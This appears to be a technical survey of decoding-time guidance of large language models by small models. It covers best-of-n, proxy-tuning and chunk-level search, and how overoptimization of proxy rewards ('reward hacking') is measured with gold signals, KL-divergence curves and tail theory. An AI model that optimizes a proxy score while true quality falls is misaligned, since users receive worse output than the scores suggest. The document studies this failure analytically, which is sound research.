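# Measuring when small-model guidance at decoding time fails: gold rewards, checkable tasks and judges

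## Small models that guide large ones, and what it means for guidance to fail

Decoding-time guidance changes what a large language model produces without changing the model itself. While the large model (the base model) generates text, a second and usually much smaller model (the guide) scores its candidate outputs or shifts its probabilities. Unguided output is what the base model produces by ordinary sampling. Guidance often helps, but the guide's score only approximates quality, so optimizing more strongly for the score can make the text worse while the score keeps rising.

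A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the probability. The system draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

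The usual way to change a model's behaviour is to tune it, which means continuing its training on chosen examples or human preferences. Tuning a very large model takes a great deal of computing and engineering, which is the main reason *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives for leaving the large model frozen. Sometimes tuning is not an option. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, worked with GPT-3.5, whose weights were private and whose interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens. A guide is also convenient because it can serve several base models, and a user can turn its influence up or down at the moment of use.

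### Reward models

Several guidance methods need a number for how good a response is, and a reward model supplies one. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that yields a single score, and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or an AI system has marked the better of the two. The standard training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns the difference between two scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

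P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as closely as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and calls the result "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The scores are not absolute because, as Lambert explains, adding the same constant to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. A reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores.

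A pair of ordinary language models, one small model before and after tuning, can do the same job. The score for any text is its log-probability under the tuned version minus its log-probability under the untuned one, so text that tuning made more likely gets a positive score. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) treats this difference as an implicit reward, because the tuned model is exactly the model that maximises it under a penalty for diverging from the untuned one. Because the difference is a sum over tokens, it can score half a sentence, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model normally scores only a finished response.

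### Four ways to guide

In best-of-n, the base model generates n complete responses independently, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The guidance strength is n, so guidance is stronger when n is larger and absent when n = 1.

Soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, replaces the last step with a lottery. The system still draws n candidates and scores them, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). This is the convention of Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Suppose three candidates have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With λ = 1 the best-scoring candidate wins about 67 percent of the time and the worst 9 percent. With λ = 3 the best-scoring one wins 95 percent of the time. As λ approaches zero all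 candidates become equally likely, which amounts to unguided sampling, and as λ grows without limit the method turns into best-of-n. For a fixed n, then, λ sets the guidance strength. (In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* λ is a temperature that divides the reward, so there a larger λ means weaker guidance.)

The third method works on individual tokens and needs no separate reward model. At every step the system runs three models on the same text, the base model and a small tuned and untuned pair, and combines their logits:

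guided logit = base logit + α × (small tuned logit − small untuned logit)

The method then applies softmax and draws the next token. Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning and write it with log-probabilities, while Liu and colleagues call it proxy-tuning and write it with logits. Both versions give the same distribution because logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant at each step, which softmax cancels. The weight α, which Zhou and colleagues write as 1/β, sets the guidance strength. Mitchell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use α = 1 in their main experiments.

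An example from Mitchell and colleagues shows how the sum is meant to combine a large model's factual knowledge with the question-answering behavior a small model learns from tuning. A user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large base model gives 45 percent to the right city, 5 percent to a wrong city and 50 percent to his year of birth, which does not answer the question. The small untuned model gives 30 percent to each city and 40 percent to the year. Tuning teaches the small model to answer the question but not which city is right, so it now gives 48 percent to each city and 4 percent to the year. Tuning has therefore multiplied the probability of each city by 1.6 and that of the year by 0.1. Applying the same factors to the large base model and rescaling raises the right city to about 85 percent.

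The same arithmetic shows how strong guidance can go wrong. Suppose the small pair slightly favors the wrong city, so that its factor for that city is 1.4 times its factor for the right one. At α = 1 this hardly matters, because the base model prefers the right city nine to one. But the weight α is an exponent on the factor, and 1.4 to the seventh power is more than ten, so at α = 7 the wrong city becomes more likely than the right one.

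Adding logits requires all three models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by combining the models' predictions byte by byte. Zhou and colleagues' chunk-level beam search avoids it by only choosing among pieces of text that the base model has written, without changing that model's probabilities.

1. Keep W partial responses, all empty at the start.
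2. For each of them, let the base model write K alternative continuations of L tokens.
3. Score each of the W × K extended texts by its log-probability under the small tuned model minus its log-probability under the small untuned model.
4. Keep the W texts with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

With W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5, the guide prunes sixteen candidates to four every five tokens. A larger W × K or a smaller L makes guidance stronger, but Zhou and colleagues warn that stronger guidance is not always better. If W is 1 and each chunk can hold an entire response, the procedure becomes best-of-n with the log-probability difference as its reward.

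### Measuring how far guidance moves the output

The settings n, λ, α and the chunk parameters have no common unit. To put them on one scale, researchers measure how far guidance has moved the distribution of outputs away from the unguided one, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the guided probabilities and Q for the unguided ones, it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outputs of P × ln(P / Q)

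The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat.

If a base model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and guidance shifts this to 90 and 10 percent, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16, which is about 0.37 nats. With no shift, it would be zero. The divergence is much larger when guidance makes rare outputs common. If "yes" had a probability of only 1 percent and guidance raised it to 50, the divergence would be about 1.61 nats. Swapping P and Q in the first example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, which is one reason why, as Lambert notes, KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one.

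There are far too many possible responses to list, so studies estimate the divergence from samples or, for best-of-n, calculate it from n alone with a formula that, strictly speaking, gives an upper bound. The divergence measures how much the outputs have changed, not whether they have improved.

These methods all approximate the distribution with the highest average reward for a given KL divergence from the base model. That distribution is found by multiplying the base model's probability for each response by exp(λ × reward) and rescaling. Nobody can sample from it directly, because rescaling would need a sum over every possible response. Soft best-of-n comes closer to it as the number of candidates grows. Emulated fine-tuning samples one token at a time, and it is approximate because it rescales at each token.

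### Three outcomes under one name

Guidance is meant to raise a score called the proxy reward, which may come from a reward model or from a pair of tuned and untuned models. People care about the gold signal, which is whatever a study treats as true quality, such as a human rating or a checked answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, relate the gap between the two to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert quotes Goodhart's original version, which says that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people try to use them for control.

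Returning the highest-scoring of many candidates makes the problem worse, because it favours those whose scores happen to overstate their quality, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse.

Studies use terms such as "reward hacking", "overoptimization" and "failure" for several different results. Three of these results should be distinguished because each is based on a different comparison.

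Overoptimization is the range of guidance strength in which the proxy reward still rises but the gold signal falls. The comparison is between a guided system and the same system under weaker guidance. The peak, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold, is the strength at which the gold signal is highest. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. In overoptimization, the proxy reward may keep rising on new prompts too, and the fault is in using that reward as the measure.

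Degradation means that the guided model scores worse than the unguided base model on the gold signal. Testing a single guidance weight is enough to detect it, without plotting a curve. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (ICLR 2026) reports that proxy-tuning can do worse than either the large model or the small tuned model alone when their pretrained knowledge differs a lot. This result is degradation, but it doesn't show whether a smaller weight would have helped.

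A shortfall is the distance between the guided result and what direct tuning of the large model would have achieved. Liu and colleagues measure the complement, the share of the gap that guidance closes:

gap closed = (guided − unguided) / (directly tuned − unguided)

A large shortfall can accompany a large gain. On arithmetic word problems, proxy-tuning raised a 70-billion-parameter model from 9.6 to 32.0 percent correct. Tuning the model directly raised it to 51.8 percent, so proxy-tuning closed 53 percent of the gap. Papers differ in what they count as zero. Mitchell and colleagues set the small tuned model at 0 and the large tuned model at 1, so a negative score on their scale means that guidance did worse than the guide alone, which is not the same as degradation. Gao and colleagues also use "shortfall" differently, for the gap between the reward the proxy predicts and the gold reward.

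The following figures are invented and describe a best-of-n system. The gold signal is the percentage of responses that expert readers accept. The same base model, tuned directly, would score 70 percent.

| n | Proxy reward | Gold signal (%) | Change from unguided (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unguided) | 0.0 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 58 | +8 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 63 | +13 |
| 64 | 2.4 | 60 | +10 |
| 256 | 2.9 | 55 | +5 |

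The gold signal peaks at n = 16. Beyond that, it drops by eight points while the proxy reward climbs from 1.8 to 2.9, so the system overoptimizes. No row falls below 50, so there is no degradation anywhere in the range. There is a shortfall throughout, because even at the peak guidance closes only 65 percent of the gap to direct tuning.

A study that compared only n = 1 with n = 256 would report a five-point gain and miss the decline. A reader who took "overoptimization" to mean that guidance does harm would discard a system that beats the base model at every setting tested, even though lowering n would fix the decline.

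### Kinds of evidence

To find overoptimization, a study has to vary the guidance strength. Studies usually plot proxy reward and the gold signal against KL divergence. With assumptions about how the two rewards relate, one can derive which shapes the resulting curves may take.

Plotting a curve takes many gold measurements, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replace people with a gold reward model, which is fixed and larger than the proxy. It labels the data used to train the proxy and later scores the outputs. This makes measurement cheap and repeatable, but "true quality" then means a score from another reward model.

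Tasks with checkable answers remove that dependence. A program can check an arithmetic answer against the known result or run generated code against tests. This works only where right answers exist, and a model trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers.

For open-ended writing, many studies use a judge, a language model that rates an output or chooses between two. They often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested output to a reference output, with ties counting half. Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate the probability that a critical user would be satisfied with a response. Judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of outputs, but a judge may reward the same surface features as the guide. The gold signal then rises along with the proxy reward, which hides the failure.

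## How a reward-versus-divergence curve is built and read

The standard plot of overoptimization has two curves. The horizontal axis shows how far guidance has moved the base model's outputs, usually as KL divergence or its square root. One curve shows the average proxy reward at each guidance strength, and the other shows the average gold signal. Both start at zero on the left, where there is no guidance.

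Overoptimization begins at the peak of the gold curve. Degradation begins later, if at all, where the gold curve drops below the zero line. Readers can see a shortfall only if the study adds a horizontal line for the directly tuned model.

### Putting two rewards on one vertical axis

The zero point and unit of a reward model are arbitrary, so Gao and colleagues adjust the raw scores before plotting them. They subtract each model's average score for the unguided responses, which puts both curves at zero on the left. They also divide the gold scores by their standard deviation, so a gain of 0.5 means half a standard deviation.

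The proxy scores also needed rescaling. The proxies had learned from labels that recorded which response the gold model preferred but not how strongly, so their score differences implied the wrong preference probabilities. Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought those probabilities closest to the gold model's on held-out pairs. They made all these adjustments after the experiments. The adjustments could not have changed the best-of-n outputs, because shifting and rescaling the scores does not change their order.

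Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the gap between the curves depends on the proxy's units and offset, and recommends reporting both rewards separately. Suppose a proxy always returns twice the gold score. The gap then widens whenever the gold score rises, yet the proxy ranks all responses perfectly and guidance never fails. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization, which should be judged by whether the gold curve falls. If the gold signal is a percentage of correct answers, the two curves have no common unit, and the point where they cross means nothing.

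Recentring the curves to start at zero also hides where each system started. Gao and colleagues guided base models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters with the same proxy. The larger model performed better overall but gained less, so it looks like the worse choice on recentred curves.

Some studies replace rewards with ranks. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) scores each returned response by its reward rank among all the candidates for the same prompt, which makes easy and hard prompts comparable. But for best-of-n, the average proxy rank is no evidence of quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, and without ties, it is n/(n+1) for any reward model, including one that scores at random. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the same number is the ceiling on best-of-n's win rate against unguided responses when the proxy itself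 is the judge. For best-of-16 that ceiling is 16/17, or about 94 percent, so a 94 percent win rate over the base model is no evidence of quality either if the judge is the reward model that did the selecting.

### The divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, studies usually calculate the horizontal position from n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation replaces each response's proxy score with its quantile u among unguided responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under unguided sampling, all quantiles are equally likely, so their density is 1. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Putting these two densities into the definition of KL divergence and integrating gives the formula.

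| n | KL (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

For large n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. A linear axis for n up to 60,000 would squeeze the range below n = 1,000 into a narrow strip at the left edge, but on a KL axis that range takes up more than half the width.

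Gao and colleagues plot reward against the square root of KL and write their fitted curves as functions of it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a reason for this choice in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the base model picks among responses without regard to reward. A guided system that diverges from the base model by K nats can then gain at most σ√(2K) on average. This limit is two standard deviations at two nats and four at eight nats. Even a perfect guide's curve therefore flattens when plotted against KL itself, which a reader could mistake for the onset of failure. When plotted against the square root of KL, the limit is a straight line, and a gold curve that bends away from it is falling behind the largest gain its divergence allows.

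### When the formula is too high

Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-n formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence, and that the error can be large. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time, and the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

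The formula is accurate when n times the base model's probability of the selected response is far below 1, because the same response then rarely appears twice among the candidates. Essays and long chains of reasoning normally meet this condition, but short factual answers do not. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for the capital of France, the formula was loose at about 20 samples. With L equally likely outputs, the true divergence levels off at around n = L.

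They propose a better estimate based on ε, the base model's probability of the selected response. A rough version averages

ln((1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε)

over many selected responses. In the two-output example this approaches 0.69, as it should. For very rare responses it comes out near ln n, almost a full nat too high, so the version they recommend blends it with the standard formula. They conjecture that this version never falls below the true divergence on average. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests agree, but they offer no proof.

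An error of this kind moves points only horizontally. The gold signal still peaks at the same n, but the peak appears at the wrong number of nats, which makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

### Every n from one pool of samples

The height of each point on the curve must be an average over many best-of-n draws. Running best-of-n separately for every n from 1 to 64 would take 2,080 responses per prompt and yield only one noisy measurement at each n. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering system that browses the web, describes a method for estimating the whole curve from one pool of responses, which Gao and colleagues also use.

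1. Draw N responses to a prompt, where N is at least as large as the largest n of interest.
2. Sort them by proxy score, lowest first, and measure the gold signal of each.
3. For each n, take a weighted average of the gold scores, giving the i-th response the weight C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).
4. Average the results over prompts.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b exceeds a. The weight is the fraction of n-member subsets in which the i-th response has the highest proxy score. Such a subset contains response i and takes its other n − 1 members from the i − 1 responses ranked below it. The weighted average therefore equals the average result of running best-of-n on every n-member subset of the pool.

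If four responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have gold scores of 0, 1, 3 and 0, then the proxy ranks a worthless response first and the best one second.

| Response | Gold score | Weight, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest proxy score) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest proxy score) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
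| Average gold score | | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0 |

The gold signal rises from 1.00 to 1.17 and then falls to zero. At n = 2 guidance helps because it filters out the weakest responses. As n grows, the result depends increasingly on the one response that the proxy overrates. Replacing the gold scores with proxy scores and keeping the same weights gives the proxy curve.

The method works with any gold signal. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, applies it to pools of 64 answers with GPT-4o's ratings as the gold signal. For large pools the binomial coefficients become very large, so *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels common factors and computes the weight as a product of simple ratios. When a proxy gives many responses the same score, their order is undefined. Assigning each tied response the average gold score of its group solves this,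 and *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes that doing so is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

Every response in the pool needs a gold measurement, including those that best-of-n would almost never return. A program that checks answers can provide these measurements with little effort, but human raters cannot.

The right end of such a curve is also less reliable than the left. At n = N, each prompt contributes only one response, the one with the highest proxy score. Even when the pool is twice as large as n, the top response carries half the weight and the next one about a quarter. Because neighbouring points reuse the same responses, the line looks smooth even when it is imprecise. The curve also cannot be extrapolated to values of n larger than the pool. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate that at n = 64 about half of all winners come from the top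 1 percent of proxy scores. A flaw in the proxy that affects only a much smaller fraction of top-scoring responses would barely change the curve up to n = 64 but could still ruin the results at n = 10,000.

### Measuring divergence for token-level guidance

When a guide shifts the logits at each step, the divergence is estimated from generated text, because it depends on how much the guide and the base model disagree and no formula gives it. The estimate is possible because the system computes both the guided and the base probabilities for every token. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the direct method, which is to sample guided responses, subtract each one's log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under guidance, and average the differences. Repeating this for several guidance weights gives the horizontal positions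 of the points.

This estimate is right on average but noisy. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that it can be negative, which a true divergence never is. In the earlier example, the guide shifts even odds of "yes" and "no" to 90 and 10 percent, a true divergence of 0.37 nats. Each sampled "yes" contributes ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and each "no" contributes ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. If three of ten samples are "no", the estimate is −0.07. About 7 percent of ten-sample batches contain three or more "no" answers.

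To reduce the noise from sampling individual tokens, Amini and colleagues compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position, summing over the whole vocabulary, and add these values along the sampled text. In the yes-or-no example, this gives 0.37 every time. For longer texts, the estimate still varies with the sampled text, but it is never noisier than the direct method. The extra computation is negligible because the probabilities are already available.

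Divergence per token can also control decoding. The system in *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) samples from the tuned model wherever the tuned and reference models diverge by more than a threshold, and from the reference model everywhere else. Varying the threshold produces a curve of reward against KL.

The sum can mislead because it grows with length, so a guide that makes responses longer raises it even if the effect on each token stays the same. The sum also has to use the probabilities that the system actually samples from, and many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Wahi's condition for a finite divergence is that the base model could have produced every guided output. If guidance brings back a token that unguided sampling would have discarded, that condition fails and the divergence is infinite.

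### Chunk-level search and models behind an interface

Chunk-level search is harder to place on the axis. The base model's probability for the final text is known, but calculating the search's probability of returning that text would require considering every set of candidates the base model might have written at every stage.

Beirami and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total divergence when the search draws n candidate chunks, keeps the best one and continues from there. The bound is the best-of-n value multiplied by the expected number of chunks, and Mudgal and colleagues use it for their plots. With four candidates and 30-token chunks, the bound for a 300-token response is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats, about the same as best-of-n with 1,600 samples. With five-token chunks, it is 38 nats.

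The second figure is probably far too high. Five-token continuations often repeat, which makes the best-of-n formula loose each of the 60 times it is applied here. The theorem also covers only searches that keep one partial response at a time. Chunk-level beam search with W greater than 1 ranks continuations of several partial responses together, so the bound does not apply to it in its current form.

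Divergence is harder to measure when users can reach a model only through an interface. If the model returns log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, as GPT-3.5 does, the base probability of any other token that guidance picks is unknown, and summing over the vocabulary is impossible. The formula for ordinary best-of-n still works because it needs only n, but nobody can check how loose it is without base probabilities. Zhou and colleagues ran chunk-level search on a black-box model with W = 2, K = 2 and chunks of 100 tokens, and scored the results with a judge and two reward models. Such scores can reveal a failure, but not the divergence at which it occurs.

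### Is KL the right horizontal axis?

The choice of horizontal axis hardly matters for detecting overoptimization in a single method. As long as guidance gets stronger from left to right, a curve that rises and then falls will still do so however the axis is stretched. KL has the further advantage of giving regular results. Gao and colleagues found that their two base models reached peak gold reward at almost the same divergence, even though one was five times the size of the other.

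KL divergence can mislead when used to compare how much different methods have optimized. Gao and colleagues also optimized against their proxies with reinforcement learning, which tunes the model's weights in many small steps towards higher reward. It used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and overoptimization also set in at a higher KL. Best-of-n stays close to the base model, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Because reinforcement learning moves further from the base model for the same gain, the higher KL at which it overoptimizes doesn't show that it resists overoptimization better.

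KL counts every change equally, whether or not it affects reward. A guide that switched all responses from British to American spelling would add many nats without changing either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and add very few. Wahi makes the same point about risk, noting that a method can move far from the base model in directions where the proxy is accurate, or stay close and concentrate on an error the proxy makes nearby. Token-level guidance may resemble reinforcement learning in this respect because it shifts the odds of every token, including those that have nothing to do with quality.

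Beirami et al. and Mudgal et al. compare methods on reward-versus-KL plots and prefer the one with more reward at the same divergence, because low divergence suggests that the base model's other abilities have survived. This is defensible if the goal is to keep divergence low, but it does not justify ranking methods' resistance to overoptimization by where their curves peak. Such plots also tend to use measured divergence for token-level guidance but upper bounds on divergence for best-of-n and chunk-level search, which puts the latter two at a disadvantage.

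Proxy reward is one alternative axis. It needs no probabilities, so it works for chunk-level search and for models available only through an interface, and it measures the quantity that guidance is meant to raise. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, but reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the two rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward. The drawback is that the axis is specific to one proxy. Two guides trained on different data have different scales, and even careful recalibration on ordinary responses does not guarantee that their extreme scores mean the same thing.

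The number of samples is exact and is the setting a user chooses, but it has no counterpart in a method that adds logits. Compute can be compared across all methods, and it often reverses the ranking that KL gives. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective declined. Best-of-n uses KL efficiently at small divergences but needs a lot of compute at large ones, and reaching 10 nats would take some 60,000 samples per prompt.

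Beirami and colleagues analyse two methods, best-of-n and rewind-and-repeat, whose ranking depends on whether they are compared at equal compute or equal divergence. Rewind-and-repeat keeps drawing responses until one scores above a threshold. With the proxy as judge, best-of-4 beats unguided responses 80 percent of the time, using four samples and 0.64 nats of divergence. If a quarter of responses pass the threshold, rewind-and-repeat also needs four samples on average and wins 87.5 percent of the time, but its divergence is 1.39 nats. If the threshold is lowered until the divergence is only 0.64 nats, its win rate drops to about 74 percent, below that of best-of-4.

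## What theory predicts about the shape of the curve

Every reward model makes errors, but only some kinds of error turn the gold curve downward. This depends on how the errors are distributed across responses, and above all on the errors in the few responses with the highest proxy rewards.

### Random noise only slows the rise

In the simplest model, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus noise that has nothing to do with quality, and both follow normal distributions. If both average zero, responses with a proxy reward of p have an average gold reward of

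p × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the same for every p, so the gold reward always rises with the proxy reward. When the noise varies as much as quality does, the fraction is one half. Best-of-16 then adds about 2.5 to the average proxy reward and 1.25 to the gold reward, in standard deviations of gold. Best-of-1,000 adds about 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between the two curves nearly doubles, yet the gold curve never falls.

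Gao and colleagues, who derive the formula, call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. Because their own gold curves did fall, they concluded that another effect was involved, mainly extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs beyond the range covered by the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and guidance would keep selecting longer answers after extra length had stopped helping. In best-of-n, every output still comes from the base model, so "beyond the range" means outputs so rare that the training data contained few or none like them.

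### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent noise can cause a downturn if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the average gold reward changes when one keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and gold reward has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's, the average returns to its unguided level.

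A very high proxy score can come from a good response or a large error. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and the proxy gives 1 to a correct response and 0 to an incorrect one, plus an error. To score 10, a correct response needs an error of 9 and an incorrect one needs an error of 10. The odds that a response scoring 10 is correct therefore equal the likelihood of an error of 9 divided by that of an error of 10. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, this ratio is about 13,000. For Laplace errors, whose likelihood falls exponentially on both sides of zero, it is 2.7 at any score of 1 or more. For errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed, it is only 1.5.

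| Proxy reward | Correct, normal errors | Correct, Laplace errors | Correct, Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

Best-of-n returns higher scores as n grows, so each column also shows where its gold curve is heading. Gui and colleagues prove the general pattern for bounded gold rewards. As n grows, the average gold reward approaches the best possible value with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and falls back to the unguided average with heavy-tailed errors. Such heavy tails therefore cause overoptimization, but at large n the curve approaches the unguided average from above, so there is no lasting degradation.

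The gold curve may start to fall only at values of n larger than those a study tests. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the gold curve turned down in every case. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, and found none that would let a system gain much reward at low divergence. These results concern the scores and are only indirect evidence about the errors, and the search covered a tiny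 part of the possible sequences. Still, they make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the downturns that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Their best-known result is that, with heavy-tailed errors, a tuned model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost zero KL divergence from the base model without improving at all. Best-of-n can't do this, because its divergence depends on n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the proxy reward of best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n.

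### Errors that depend on quality

Even normally distributed errors can turn the curve downward if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct answer then outscores an incorrect one 71 percent of the time. If half of all answers are correct, the probability that an answer is correct is 60 percent at a score of 3, 37 percent at a score of 4 and 12 percent at a score of 5.

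Going from one sample to two raises accuracy whenever the reward model scores the correct answer higher in more than half of the pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer. At large n, the outcome depends only on whether the highest scores belong to correct or incorrect answers. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the highest scores come from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the averages. A reward model's accuracy on pairs, which developers usually report, therefore predicts whether the curve rises at first but not where it ends up at large n.

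Yano and colleagues estimate where incorrect answers catch up:

n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

In the example, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation of the incorrect answers is 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* rises to about 3,000. The formula is a rough approximation, and it gives the point where the two highest scores are equal, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks. But it explains why two similar reward models can fail at very different values of n.

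Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for normal errors whose spread depends on the gold reward. As n grows, best-of-n converges to the quality level at which the proxy is noisiest. If that level is below average, best-of-n causes degradation, not just overoptimization. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

### How many times the curve can turn

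All these cases fit into one description, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the proxy rewards. As in the derivation of the KL formula, let u, from 0 to 1, be a response's percentile by proxy reward, so that the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If gold(u) is the average gold reward at percentile u, the average gold reward of best-of-n is

integral from 0 to 1 of gold(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

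An extra sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and when n is large, the old and new winners are both at very high percentiles. The gold curve around a given n therefore reflects gold(u) near the percentile 1 − 1/n.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" describes how the average gold reward changes as guidance grows stronger. For best-of-n and several related methods, they conclude that it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The slope of gold(u) at the two ends of the ranking determines which case applies.

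| Slope of gold(u) at the lowest percentiles | Slope at the highest percentiles | Gold curve as guidance gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Rises throughout |
| Up | Down | Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") |
| Down | Up | Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") |
| Down | Down | Falls from the start |

The theorem proves less than the title suggests. It shows that the curve inevitably has at most one turning point, so steady improvement remains possible.

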